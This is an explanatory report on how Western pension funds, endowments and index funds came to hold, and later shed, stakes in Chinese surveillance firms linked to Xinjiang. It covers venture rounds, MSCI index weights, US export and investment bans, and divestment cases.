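# Western investors and index funds holding Xinjiang-linked surveillance and AI firms

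## How Western savings reached the companies, 2014 to mid-2019

Pension funds, university endowments and index funds in the United States, Canada and Europe have held stakes in Chinese companies that make surveillance cameras and recognition software. Human rights groups and the US government accuse five of these companies, Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek, SenseTime and Megvii, of supplying the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of the Xinjiang region in north-west China. Many of the investors did not choose the companies themselves. Their money went through private funds, whose managers bought stakes in young companies before they were publicly listed, or through index funds, which buy whatever a stock index contains. Both routes were legal, and remained so after October 2019, when the US Commerce Department put all five companies on an export blacklist through the Bureau of Industry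 and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019).

The campaign in Xinjiang began in late 2016. In May 2019, Human Rights Watch reported mass arbitrary detention, forced political indoctrination and restrictions on movement among the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. It cited estimates that the authorities were holding up to one million people in "political education" camps. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a data system that gathers personal information and flags people for officers to investigate. Beijing denies any mistreatment and describes the camps as vocational training meant to stamp out religious extremism (Herbst-Bayliss and McLaughlin, *U.S. pension funds took positions in blacklisted Chinese surveillance company*, 2019).

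### The five companies

Hikvision is the world's largest maker of video surveillance equipment. Its shares have traded in Shenzhen since May 2010, and state-owned corporations hold more than 40 per cent of them, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series*. Its ties to Xinjiang are the best documented of the five. In 2017 it signed five contracts worth about $275 million in total with public security authorities there. Healy's 2022 white paper for the trade publication IPVM, *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, traces them through contract documents and Hikvision's financial filings. The contract for Moyu County covers cameras at all 967 mosques in the county, about 35,000 cameras in the wider network, and a surveillance system for a detention camp.

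Hikvision said in 2019 that it did not know where or how people used its products. That is hard to reconcile with the contracts, under which it agreed to operate the systems as well as install them, in one case until 2040. It has pointed to a review by Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues whom it hired in 2019. Prosper did not find that Hikvision had entered the projects intending to "knowingly engage in human rights abuses", but the company has released only one excerpt of his report. In December 2024 Hikvision announced that it had ended its contracts with five local governments in Xinjiang (Reuters, 2024). Hikvision (2025) says that it now upholds the human rights principles of the UN Global Compact, which it joined in 2024.

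Dahua is another camera maker listed in Shenzhen. IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance*, from November 2018, put its Xinjiang work at nearly $1 billion across five projects. The largest, in Yarkant County, included police stations that Dahua was to build and run for nine years, but work there had stopped halfway because of a government crackdown on debt. IPVM found no evidence that Dahua supplied the camps directly. Dahua told worried shareholders that it was "a purely commercial entity" and obeyed local law.

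iFlytek, the third Shenzhen-listed company, makes speech recognition software. Human Rights Watch (2017) identified it as the designated supplier of the voice-pattern collection systems that Xinjiang police bureaus had bought, and wrote to ask about its dealings with the Ministry of Public Security. iFlytek did not reply.

SenseTime, based in Hong Kong, and Megvii, based in Beijing, develop facial recognition software and were still private companies in 2019. Until March 2019, SenseTime owned 51 per cent of a joint venture with Leon Technology, which supplied surveillance systems to the Xinjiang authorities. It had also held 49 per cent of SenseNets, a company that left a database on about 2.5 million people in Xinjiang unsecured on the internet. SenseTime said it had "no direct business in Xinjiang" and knew of no use of its technology there.

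The public evidence against Megvii was the weakest. In May 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that the police app for the Integrated Joint Operations Platform used Megvii's Face++ software. Dai reported in *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang* that Human Rights Watch corrected this a month later, saying the Face++ code in the app was inoperable and nobody had ever actively used it. The main remaining evidence was Megvii's own announcement at a 2017 trade fair in Ürümqi, the regional capital, that it would give technical support to a police video laboratory in Xinjiang. Megvii later said that it had never had a contract with the laboratory.

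### Through private funds

A pension fund or endowment that wants to invest in companies like SenseTime before they list usually does so through a venture capital or private equity firm. It commits a sum to one of the firm's funds, which makes it a limited partner in that fund. The firm calls in the money over several years as it finds companies to back. When a company raises a round of funding, the firm buys newly issued shares, so the cash goes to the company and pays for its growth. If the company later lists or is acquired, the firm sells its shares and passes the proceeds, less its fees, to the limited partners.

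Ilya Strebulaev, a professor at Stanford's business school, told BuzzFeed News that limited partners can shape a fund's overall portfolio when they negotiate the agreement, for example by settling which sectors it may invest in, but take no part in the decision to back a given company. Another investor said that agreements sometimes rule out firearms or gambling, but had never seen a clause about human rights.

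*US Universities And Retirees Are Funding The Technology Behind China's Surveillance State* (Mac, 2019), a BuzzFeed News investigation published on 30 May 2019, gives the fullest account of the original investors in these chains. Mac began with the firms known to have invested in SenseTime and Megvii, then used PitchBook, a commercial private equity database, and public financial disclosures to find out who had committed money to those firms. He identified six universities and at least 19 public pension plans or retirement systems with an indirect interest in at least one of the two companies. Fourteen of the pension plans held their stake in SenseTime through a single firm, Silver Lake.

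| Private firm | Company and funding round | Limited partners that Mac named |
|---|---|---|
| IDG Capital | SenseTime, $10 million, 2014 | University of Michigan, Rockefeller Foundation, Breyer Capital |
| Qiming Venture Partners | Megvii, first in 2014, then a $100 million round in late 2016 | Princeton, Duke, MIT, Mayo Clinic, Robert Wood Johnson Foundation |
| Silver Lake | SenseTime, $600 million, spring 2018 | 14 public pension plans, among them those of California (CalPERS), Texas teachers, Washington State and Los Angeles County |
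| GGV Capital | Megvii, $750 million, early 2019 | University of Texas System, Northwestern, Oregon State Treasury |

The sums are totals for rounds that included other investors, so they give little indication of how much any one firm put in. Other sources support some of the links. Fortune (2018) had already described Jim Breyer, the founder of Breyer Capital, as an indirect investor in SenseTime through IDG. Bloomberg reported GGV's stake in Megvii again in 2023, when a US House committee opened an inquiry into American venture firms.

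The counts are a minimum, since many limited partners have no duty to publish their commitments. They probably also overrepresent public pension plans, which disclose more than private endowments and foundations do. More seriously, Mac gave no figure for how much of any one institution's money had reached either company, so readers can't check his claim that American institutions had been "central" to some of the big rounds. SenseTime had also raised money from the e-commerce group Alibaba, and Megvii from the private equity arm of the Bank of China and from a state-owned fund.

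A firm like Qiming runs a series of funds, each with its own limited partners, and investing in one fund gives no stake in what the others buy. Mac tied the Mayo Clinic and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation to Qiming Venture Partners V, a fund that held Megvii. Princeton, Duke and MIT are probably linked to Megvii too, but the evidence is weaker because Mac tied them only to the firm.

Most of the institutions declined to comment or did not answer. Princeton told Mac, as limited partners usually do, that it could not control which companies an outside manager picked. Of the 14 pension plans behind Silver Lake, only the Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association (LACERA) discussed its stake. It said that it expected "robust human rights practices" of its investment partners, that its rights as a limited partner were restricted, and that it was in contact with Silver Lake to evaluate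 its exposure. Silver Lake declined to comment. Gary Rieschel, Qiming's founding managing partner, wrote that the firm had sold nearly all its position in Megvii over the previous year, but did not say what the firm had earned.

One private equity investor in SenseTime did explain the decision to Mac, anonymously. He said his firm had weighed the human rights issues before investing and had gone ahead because the likely gain for its limited partners was large. Those partners had no vote on the decision. He compared the investment to backing an American defence company or a gun maker, whose investors, in his view, are not responsible for how customers use the product.

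Two members of Congress called for scrutiny within weeks. Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, said in BuzzFeed News' *US Lawmakers Want An Examination Of The US Money Funding Surveillance Tech* that China was using American capital markets to help finance human rights abuses, and added, "We must stop this, period." He did not directly address the Florida state retirement system's investment in Silver Lake. Representative Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, wanted to find out which American institutions were investing in the tracking of Uyghurs and how to use "financial pressure to discourage this abuse". He also did not directly address the New York State Teachers' Retirement System's indirect investment in SenseTime. Rubio and Suozzi were each leading a version of the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act, a bill to sanction people and companies involved in the abuses. Five of the 17 senators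 who supported it came from states whose public pension plans had an indirect stake in SenseTime or Megvii.

### Through the index

Anyone with access to the Shenzhen exchange could buy shares in Hikvision, Dahua and iFlytek without such a chain. Unlike in a venture round, the buyer normally pays another shareholder, and the company receives nothing directly.

For a long time, few foreigners could easily buy A-shares, the shares of mainland Chinese companies that trade in Shanghai or Shenzhen. Stock Connect, a trading link with Hong Kong, made it easier. In June 2017 MSCI, an American firm that compiles stock indexes, announced that it would begin adding A-shares to its Emerging Markets Index. Passive funds hold the shares in an index at roughly their index weights, so when MSCI adds a stock, the funds that track the index generally have to buy it.

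MSCI does not count a company at its full market value. It starts from the free float, meaning the shares that actually trade, and leaves out blocks that a government or a founder keeps. For A-shares it also applies a 30 per cent limit on foreign ownership. Then comes the partial inclusion factor, which MSCI's *China A Shares Inclusion Implementation Q&A* (2018) defines as the proportion of this adjusted value that enters the index. MSCI set the factor at 2.5 per cent on 1 June 2018, when 226 A-shares went in, and at 5 per cent that September. In February 2019 MSCI (2019) announced that it would raise the factor to 20 per cent in three steps, in May, August and November. The weight of any A-share follows from this:

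weight = (market value × share open to foreign investors × inclusion factor) ÷ (adjusted value of every company in the index)

Suppose a hypothetical company has a market value of $50 billion, and the state and the founders keep 40 per cent of the shares. The other 60 per cent trade freely, but because of the foreign ownership limit, the index can count only 30 per cent of the company's shares, worth $15 billion. At an inclusion factor of 5 per cent, $750 million of that enters the index. If the index totals $6 trillion on the same basis, the company has a weight of 0.0125 per cent, and a saver with $10,000 in a fund that tracks the index owns $1.25 of the company. Once the factor rises to 20 per cent, the saver owns about $5 (slightly less, because the index total grows as well).

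Those amounts are trivial for one person. A pension fund with $10 billion in the same index would first hold $1.25 million of the company and then about $5 million, without anyone at the fund ever making a decision about the company.

The real totals for A-shares as a group were larger. After the September 2018 step, 236 A-shares made up 0.75 per cent of the Emerging Markets Index (MSCI, 2018), or $75 of every $10,000. MSCI (2019) put the group at 472 shares and about 4 per cent of the index, or $400, when the last step was complete in November 2019. In *The World Comes to China* (2018), MSCI estimated that the first 5 per cent could bring about $22 billion into the added shares. Campos and Shen (2019) put the potential inflow from the rise to 20 per cent at more than $80 billion in *MSCI to quadruple weighting of China A-shares in its global benchmarks*. Only a small part of either sum would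 have gone to surveillance companies.

Herbst-Bayliss and McLaughlin reported that Hikvision entered MSCI's Emerging Markets Index in 2018. American pension funds came to hold iFlytek through an iShares fund that tracks the same index. MSCI selected companies based on their size and whether foreigners could trade their shares through Stock Connect. Before it quadrupled the inclusion factor, MSCI consulted investors around the world and found "overwhelming support". The reservations it passed on were about hedging instruments, settlement times and trading holidays, and MSCI raised no question in its announcement about what any of the companies sold. By then IPVM had published its findings on Dahua's and Hikvision's contracts in Xinjiang.

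Besides the index funds, some investors chose to buy Hikvision. About a fifth of global emerging market funds owned it in 2018, according to the consultancy Copley Fund Research. Two of the European funds that owned it marketed themselves as sustainable or socially responsible, according to a Financial Times article excerpted in the blog post *Hikvision in top three most favoured A-shares* (2019). The Vontobel MTX Sustainable EM Leaders fund bought shares in 2017, a year before MSCI added the company, and at the end of March 2019 held about 0.88 per cent of its $3.8 billion in Hikvision, or some $33 million. It had sold all its shares by June. Candriam, another European manager, bought its first stake between November 2018 and March 2019, when reports about the camps were already widespread. It said it had taken the US government's criticisms into account but would exclude a company only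 on strong evidence of "repeated, significant and systematic violations" of international standards. It kept the shares and planned to raise the ethics of facial recognition with Hikvision later that year.

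## From the export blacklist to removal from the indexes, October 2019 to January 2021

On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added 28 organisations to the Entity List, its register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Twenty were government bodies: the Xinjiang public security bureau, 18 bureaus beneath it and the region's police college. The other eight were the companies Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, Meiya Pico and Yixin. The Commerce Department accused the police bodies of human rights abuses against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, and the companies of enabling the abuses. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the department had used the list against companies over human rights abuses that did not involve American exports.

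Anyone sending the companies goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needed a licence, and for most items the bureau would presume denial. In practice this barred American companies from supplying components, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *U.S. Blacklists Eight Chinese Technology Firms Over Alleged Human Rights Issues* (2019). The rule did not cover share ownership, so pension funds could still buy Hikvision shares and MSCI had no legal reason to change its indexes. MSCI completed its expansion of A-shares in November 2019, a month after Washington blacklisted Hikvision, so passive funds tracking its Emerging Markets Index presumably bought more of the company's shares.

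### Who sold and who held on

Six days after the rule took effect, Herbst-Bayliss and McLaughlin reported for Reuters on which American funds owned Hikvision.

| Investor | Hikvision holding | Response or later change |
|---|---|---|
| California State Teachers' Retirement System (CalSTRS) | 4.35 million shares, June 2018 | "Tracking the situation" |
| New York State Teachers' Retirement System | 26,402 shares at the end of 2018, 81,802 in June 2019 | Monitoring |
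| Florida Retirement System | 1.8 million shares, June 2019 | Consulting its outside managers |
| New York State Common fund | 2.7 million shares, March 2019 | Sold in May 2019 |
| Artisan Developing World Fund | $66 million, March 2019 | No shares by the end of June 2019 |

The CalSTRS figure was already 15 months old. Reuters valued that holding at $24 million. At the same price per share, Florida's holding was worth about $10 million and the New York teachers' about $450,000. Florida's fund managed more than $200 billion, so Hikvision made up roughly 0.005 per cent of it.

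The New York teachers' fund more than tripled its holding in six months, apparently without anyone there choosing to buy more. A spokesman said the fund held the shares mainly in passive portfolios that tracked an MSCI index of markets outside the United States. MSCI had raised the weight of A-shares in May, which probably accounts for much of the increase.

Meanwhile, managers who picked their own shares were selling Hikvision. The share of global emerging market funds that owned the company fell from 20 per cent in 2018 to 9 per cent, according to Copley Fund Research. Index funds had little freedom to sell, so most of the fall must have come from these managers. Their motives are less clear. Reuters connected the selling with bad publicity, but the New York State Common fund declined to give a reason and Artisan didn't respond. Some managers may have objected to what Hikvision was doing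 in Xinjiang, while others may only have expected sanctions, since in August 2019 the US government had barred its agencies from buying Hikvision equipment.

Trustees of an Alaska state fund were considering investing in a China fund run by the British manager Schroders. Hikvision was among that fund's largest holdings, and some trustees worried about "headline risks". Jack Lee, who ran the China fund, told them in June 2019 that Hikvision would "try to avoid that kind of business" but did not necessarily know how people used its equipment. By then Hikvision had held its five Xinjiang contracts for about two years. Reuters could not determine whether the Alaska fund invested.

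Florida's pension fund still held Hikvision shares after the blacklisting, and in May 2020 Senator Rubio and Representative Michael Waltz, both Florida Republicans, complained to the state officials who oversee it. They noted in their letter (Office of Representative Waltz, 2020) that Florida already barred the fund from investing in companies that did business with Cuba or boycotted Israel. A state could evidently order its public pension fund to exclude companies on political grounds.

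### The Thrift Savings Plan

The longest American dispute concerned shares that the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement savings plan for US federal employees and members of the military, had not yet bought. In April 2020 the plan held about $594 billion for 5.9 million people. Its international fund, the I Fund, then worth about $40 billion, tracked an MSCI index of developed markets that contained no mainland Chinese shares. In November 2017 the plan's governing board voted to switch to a broader MSCI index, the All Country World ex USA Investable Market Index, which added shares from Canada, smaller companies and emerging markets, including Hikvision's. The board then had to seek new bids for managing the money, so it still had not made the switch in 2019.

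Rubio and Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, led a Senate campaign to stop it. In an October 2019 letter, reproduced by Vote Smart (2019), senators from both parties noted that Hikvision had recently been added to the Entity List. Their complaints concerned human rights, suppliers of the Chinese military, a company that had broken US sanctions and poor accounting in China.

Michael Kennedy, the board's chairman, replied in November with a defence that any index investor could have used. He explained that the law required the board to act solely in the interest of the plan's members and to use a commonly recognised index that gave a "reasonably complete representation" of stock markets outside the United States (Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board, 2019). He also noted that the ten largest listed American companies and the ten largest federal contractors all offered their employees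 emerging market shares. If the government wanted to stop Americans from investing in a company, he wrote, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces sanctions, could ban the investment. The company would then drop out of the index, and the same rule would apply to every American saver.

The financial case for the switch was weaker than his letter suggests. Aon, the board's consultant, expected international shares as a whole to return 7.9 per cent a year over 30 years, against 7.5 per cent for developed markets alone. The broader group was also slightly more volatile. Aon calculated a Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a riskless investment divided by the volatility, of 0.27 for the broader group and 0.26 for developed markets. An extra 0.4 percentage points a year would matter to someone saving for decades, if the forecast were right. But it came from adding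 all emerging markets, and the letter contained no estimate of how much depended on China.

On 22 November 2019, the two Florida senators then asked Donald Trump to replace the board's members (Office of Senator Rick Scott, *Senators Rick Scott and Marco Rubio to President Trump*, 2019). All five members were serving on expired terms when Trump nominated three people to the board early in May 2020. On 11 May his national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, and his economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, wrote to the labour secretary, Eugene Scalia. They called the switch "risky and unjustified", partly because the United States might impose sanctions on China over Covid-19. Scalia wrote to Kennedy the same day, telling the board to halt the switch "at the direction of President Trump". FedSmith (2020), a news site for federal employees, published his letter.

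Scalia probably had no power to order this. The law gives the board authority over investment policy, so his letter was only a recommendation, as Alper (2020) pointed out in *Trump pressures federal pension to halt planned Chinese stock purchases*. Two days later the board voted unanimously to defer the switch. The Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board (2020) attributed the decision to the economic effects of the pandemic and to the three nominations. Given the timing, Alper was surely right that the board bent to pressure from the White House.

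The members showed their reluctance. Ronald McCray said their fiduciary duty had "compelled" the 2017 decision, according to Government Executive's *TSP Board Delays International Fund Change Amid White House Pressure* (2020). Given Aon's figures, "compelled" seems too strong. Dana Bilyeu repeated that the Treasury should decide where Americans may invest, so that everyone would face the same restrictions. Jacqueline Simon of the American Federation of Government Employees, a union, told Alper that members wanted investments that passed a fiduciary test rather than a political one. She added that anyone who disliked the I Fund could avoid it.

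The Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board never adopted the index it had chosen in 2017. In November 2023 it voted unanimously for a version that leaves out both China and Hong Kong (Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board, 2023), and the I Fund has used that version since the end of July 2024 (Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board, 2025). The new index covers 5,621 companies, compared with 798 in the index it replaced. Aon's argument for leaving out China was based on trading costs, not human rights. It reasoned that if Washington restricted more Chinese shares, a fund this large might have to sell them just as the price was falling.

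So the I Fund never owned Hikvision. The board's *TSP Fact Sheet* (2023) confirms that the fund had never invested in mainland China. Since June 2022, though, members have been able to invest in about 4,700 outside mutual funds that the board doesn't select, and some of those may hold Chinese shares.

### A Danish fund and a Norwegian one

AkademikerPension, a Danish pension fund, tried engagement, which means an investor keeps its shares in a company and presses it to change or to disclose information. From 2019, Hikvision promised the fund a report on how the company managed human rights and on its role in Xinjiang. In July 2020, the fund still had not received the report and put Hikvision in quarantine. IPE, a trade publication for pension funds, explained that the fund would buy no more shares until it had decided what to do.

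In September 2020 AkademikerPension excluded the Chinese state and every company in which the state owned more than half the shares. This didn't cover Hikvision, because the state owned only about 40 per cent of it. The fund then assessed Hikvision as a private company and excluded it from 20 November, selling shares worth 17 million Danish kroner (€2.3 million). "In short, we have lost patience with the company," said Jens Munch Holst, the chief executive (Exelerating, *AkademikerPension excludes Chinese company Hikvision and sells securities worth DKK 17 million*, 2020). He said Hikvision had promised improvement but couldn't document it. The fund kept more than 1.2 billion kroner in other Chinese companies.

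More than a year of engagement had produced a promise but no report. This is a single case, and Hikvision may have had little reason to satisfy a shareholder with such a small stake.

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, a much larger investor, owned 0.32 per cent of Hikvision at the end of 2018, worth 954 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $110 million. The fund's Council on Ethics advises Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the money. The council assesses whether there is an unacceptable risk that a company is contributing to serious human rights violations. It looks for a connection between the company's work and the abuse. The company must also have contributed actively, or have known about the abuse without trying to prevent it. Finally, the abuse must be continuing or likely to happen again.

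In January 2020 the council concluded that Hikvision met this test and recommended that the fund exclude it. Hikvision cited a review by its own lawyer in its defence, but the council answered that the company's intent was not decisive. The *Recommendation to exclude Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co Ltd from investment* (2020) gave weight to the length of the Xinjiang contracts, which committed the company to running the systems for 11 to 21 years. Hikvision also objected that the US sanctions were politically motivated and that the council relied too much on outside media, but the company had confirmed the five projects in its own half-year report for 2019.

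On 11 September 2020 Norges Bank wrote that it would not process the recommendation because the fund no longer held any Hikvision shares, and four days later the Council on Ethics withdrew it. Norway never formally excluded the company, although some press reports, including IPE's, described the episode as an exclusion. The council's account gives no reason for the sale.

### The investment ban and the indexes

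AkademikerPension's exclusion came eight days after Trump signed Executive Order 13959, on 12 November 2020. The order did not bind the Danish fund, which didn't mention it. Unlike the Entity List, the order barred American investors from buying the publicly traded securities of companies that the US government had designated as "Communist Chinese military companies", starting on 11 January 2021. The ban also covered securities that gave exposure to those shares, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Issues Executive Order Prohibiting Investments* (2020) set out, so Americans could not get around it by buying an index fund. An amendment in January 2021 gave them until that November to sell what they already owned.

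In the order, *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Communist Chinese Military Companies*, Trump (2020) declared that China was "increasingly exploiting United States capital" to develop and modernise its forces. The ban first applied to 31 companies that the Defense Department had already named, according to Kelley Drye's *New Executive Order Targets Investments in Chinese Companies Linked to the Military*. They included Hikvision and its main state-owned shareholder, China Electronics Technology Group. That link may be why Hikvision was on the list and Dahua and iFlytek were not. Hikvision called its inclusion "groundless".

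The three main index providers all responded within about five weeks. FTSE Russell was first, announcing that it would drop eight companies, including Hikvision, from its global indexes on 21 December (City A.M., *FTSE Russell drops eight Chinese companies after Trump order*). It later removed Hikvision from its China A50 index too, effective 7 January. Shen and Westbrook's *FTSE Russell to remove SMIC and Hikvision from China indexes* reports that FTSE Russell had consulted fund managers, brokerages and regulators. S&P Dow Jones Indices was second, announcing on 10 December that it would remove ten companies' shares, also before trading on 21 December (Galbraith, 2020, *S&P DJI removes Chinese firms from indexes after U.S. order*).

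MSCI took longest, collecting the views of more than 100 investors and other market participants, inside and outside the United States, between 20 November and 4 December. On 15 December MSCI (2020) announced that it would delete ten securities, issued by seven companies, at the close of business on 5 January 2021. Together the ten securities, which included Hikvision's, made up 0.28 per cent of its emerging markets investable index, or $28 of every $10,000 in a fund that tracked it.

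MSCI's reason was that investors could no longer trade the shares easily. The ban stopped Americans from buying them, and market participants elsewhere said they would have trouble too. A European pension fund might be free to own Hikvision but depend on an American bank, broker or custodian (a firm that holds securities for investors) to buy and hold the shares. If those firms refused to handle Hikvision, the fund could not match an index that contained it. S&P gave a similar reason in a statement quoted in CGTN's *S&P DJI delists Chinese firms after U.S. order* (2020), saying that the order might affect investors' ability to replicate its indexes. When it removed more companies in January, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2021) also cited the sanctions section of its published methodology. MSCI had no such explicit rule and said only that it would consider writing one.

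This argument was practical and reasonable for a company that sells indexes to people who have to copy them, but MSCI had an alternative. It calculates indexes and does not own the shares in them, so it could have left Hikvision in the main index and offered Americans a separate version without it. Instead, it removed the banned shares from the main indexes and launched parallel ones that kept them, for investors who could still hold them. It also left the shares in its China A Onshore indexes, according to MSCI's *Q&A* (2021).

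A European fund that stayed with the standard index would therefore sell Hikvision because of an American order that did not apply to the fund. Tariq Dennison, a fund manager in Hong Kong, said in Reuters' *MSCI chops Chinese firms from some of its global indexes* that non-US investors could choose the parallel indexes, but that many "follow whatever the big US houses are doing anyway". Hikvision's shares fell 1.4 per cent the day after MSCI's announcement.

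MSCI made no finding about Xinjiang or human rights in its announcement or in the longer explanation it published in March 2021. Its list of deletions also suggests that human rights were not the reason for them. The Commerce Department had blacklisted Hikvision, Dahua and iFlytek on the same day and on the same human rights grounds, but of the three, MSCI deleted only Hikvision. Kennedy had described the system correctly in his November 2019 letter to the senators. It took an investment ban to get a company out of the index, and Hikvision was the only one of the three under such a ban.

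## What stayed in the funds after the investment ban, 2021 to 2026

After MSCI deleted Hikvision in January 2021, Americans could still legally buy shares in Dahua and iFlytek, because Executive Order 13959 covered only companies that the US government had tied to the Chinese military. On 3 June 2021 President Joe Biden amended the order to cover surveillance technology as well, which allowed the Treasury to ban investment in all five companies. The Treasury kept Hikvision under the ban and added SenseTime and Megvii, but it never added Dahua or iFlytek.

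### The new test and its gaps

Under the amended order, the Treasury decides which companies Americans may not invest in, after consulting the State Department and, where appropriate, the Defense Department. It can name any company that works or has worked in the defence or surveillance technology sector of China's economy, and any company that owns or is owned by one. The names go on the NS-CMIC List, which replaced the earlier list of "Communist Chinese military companies" on the day Biden signed the amendment.

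The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the list. In *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions*, a set of answers to investors' questions, OFAC said it expected to focus on companies that help to watch people outside China and on companies whose surveillance technology could be used to monitor religious or ethnic minorities or to support serious human rights abuse. The second description closely matches the accusations about Xinjiang.

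Once the Treasury adds a company to the investment ban, Americans have 60 days before they are barred from buying its publicly traded securities and 365 days to sell what they already own, though they don't have to sell. A fund or other investor that keeps the shares can still collect cash dividends but can't reinvest them in the company. After the 365 days, it needs OFAC's permission to sell.

The ban has some large gaps. It applies only to companies whose names exactly match an entry on the NS-CMIC List, so Americans can buy shares in their subsidiaries unless the Treasury has named those too. By contrast, when OFAC freezes a company's assets, the "50 per cent rule" automatically extends the sanctions to any business at least half owned by that company. The ban also does not cover private stakes, so it would not have stopped any of the venture rounds that financed SenseTime and Megvii.

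Foreign investors may still buy the banned shares. American managers may run foreign funds that hold them, and American banks may settle trades and hold the shares for foreign clients. In late 2020, investors outside the United States had told MSCI that they would have trouble trading Hikvision. OFAC's answers should have removed much of that difficulty for a European pension fund, but American investors also had to be able to use MSCI's standard indexes.

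The third relevant American list, the Defense Department's 1260H List of Chinese military companies, does not by itself bar investment. The current version, from June 2026, is in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

| Company | Entity List | NS-CMIC List | 1260H List, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Added October 2019 | Added June 2021 | Yes |
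| Dahua | Added October 2019 | No | Yes |
| iFlytek | Added October 2019 | No | No |
| SenseTime | Added October 2019 | Added 10 December 2021 | Yes |
| Megvii | Added October 2019 | Added 16 December 2021 | No |

The Defense Department took Megvii off the 1260H List in January 2025, a year after adding it, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition, digital ID firms land on DoD's list*. Megvii stayed under the investment ban because the Treasury Department keeps a separate list and applies different tests.

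The Defense Department cited ties to the Chinese state and its armed forces, not Xinjiang, when it listed the other three companies. It described Hikvision as indirectly owned by the agency that manages state companies and directly affiliated with the People's Liberation Army. It listed SenseTime and Dahua for their links to the same agency and to China's industry ministry.

Dahua's absence from the NS-CMIC List is hard to explain from the wording of the order. Dahua makes surveillance cameras, as Hikvision does, and the order allows the Treasury to name such companies but does not require it to. The Treasury seems simply to have stopped adding names. In May 2026, OFAC's *Sanctions List Service*, the web page where it publishes its lists, still showed 16 December 2021 as the date of the list's last update.

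### SenseTime lists and Megvii does not

The U.S. Treasury added SenseTime to its investment ban list on 10 December 2021, when the company was about to sell shares in Hong Kong. In *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, the Treasury based the decision on a wholly owned subsidiary, Shenzhen Sensetime Technology, which it accused of developing facial recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. It also cited patent applications in which the subsidiary had highlighted its ability to recognise Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses or masks. In its *Company Statement*, SenseTime called the accusations unfounded and said it had been "caught in the middle of geopolitical tension".

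SenseTime postponed the sale for about a week. Its cornerstone investors, who commit to buying a fixed amount of stock before an offering opens to others, had included overseas firms. SenseTime replaced them with Chinese investors, many of them state-backed, and excluded Americans from the new offering. It raised about $740 million and began trading on 30 December.

The ban did not formally apply to that sale, because under OFAC's notice it would take effect only on 8 February 2022. The notice also named SenseTime Group Limited, which is registered in Hong Kong, whereas the seller was its Cayman Islands parent, SenseTime Group Inc. Under OFAC's exact-name rule, Americans could apparently have bought the parent's shares even after February. SenseTime probably excluded Americans as a precaution, since the Treasury could have added the parent at any time. The Defense Department's June 2026 list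 does name SenseTime Group, Inc., but it doesn't restrict share purchases.

The Treasury's action changed who bought SenseTime's new shares but did not stop the company from raising money. Silver Lake and IDG Capital, which had already invested American money in the company, did not have to sell their stakes, and the listing gave early backers a public market where they could sell later.

Megvii's backers never got a public listing. The company applied to list in Hong Kong in August 2019, but the US government put it on the Entity List that October, and the application lapsed in early 2020. Megvii then applied in Shanghai and withdrew in 2024. In the meantime, the Treasury had added Megvii Technology Limited and seven other companies to the NS-CMIC List, as JD Supra's *U.S. Expands Sanctions* records. They included Leon Technology, SenseTime's former partner in the Xinjiang joint venture.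 The ban on buying Megvii's shares had little immediate effect because none were publicly traded, although it would have kept Americans out of a later listing. The earlier export blacklisting may have done more to prevent the Hong Kong listing, but investors in 2019 also had doubts about loss-making technology companies, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

### What pension funds and index funds still held

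Hong Kong Watch, a human rights group based in London, published studies in 2021 and 2022 of how Western pension money reached companies linked to abuses in Xinjiang. It used funds' published holdings and, in the later study, the lists of companies in MSCI's indexes. It found, for example, that the fund that invests British Columbia's public pensions held a $45 million stake in Hikvision.

Many of the other companies in the Hong Kong Watch studies were accused of using Uyghur forced labour, and a factory that takes workers from a state labour programme may have nothing to do with cameras or police databases. The overall totals therefore don't show how much pension money was in surveillance companies.

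The same problem affects the largest American count, which the US House Select Committee on the CCP published in April 2024. *How American Financial Institutions Provide Billions of Dollars to PRC Companies* used 2023 data on fund holdings to look for Chinese companies on any of 11 US government lists, and their subsidiaries and affiliates. It found $6.457 billion invested in 63 companies, across 526 funds and 152 asset managers.

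The figure is only the value of the shares the funds held, although the committee wrote that financial institutions had "provided" this money to the companies.

Most of the money, $5.331 billion, was in companies on the 1260H List, the US Defense Department's list of companies it says are linked to the Chinese military, or in their subsidiaries. The biggest holding, worth $1.126 billion, was China Overseas Land & Investment, a property developer that belongs to a state construction group on that list. Another $403 million was in companies that the US government accuses of using forced labour, or in their affiliates.

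The funds held $134 million of iFlytek and $46 million of Dahua. The combined $180 million was about 2.8 per cent of the committee's total and about half of the $359 million that the funds held directly in companies on the Entity List. The committee counted a further $73 million in 360 Security Technology, an internet security company that the Commerce Department has accused of enabling surveillance in Xinjiang.

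The amounts were again tiny for an individual saver. BlackRock's biggest emerging markets index fund, with $70.9 billion, had 0.78 per cent of its money in companies that the committee counted, or $78 of every $10,000. If iFlytek's share of that $78 matched its share of the committee's total, a saver with $10,000 in the fund owned about $1.60 of iFlytek.

The committee found no direct holdings in companies on the NS-CMIC List, so the ban was evidently working as written, but the funds held $2.856 billion in subsidiaries of those companies. For example, American funds held $178 million in publicly traded subsidiaries of AVIC, a state aircraft maker that is on the list and builds China's J-20 stealth fighter.

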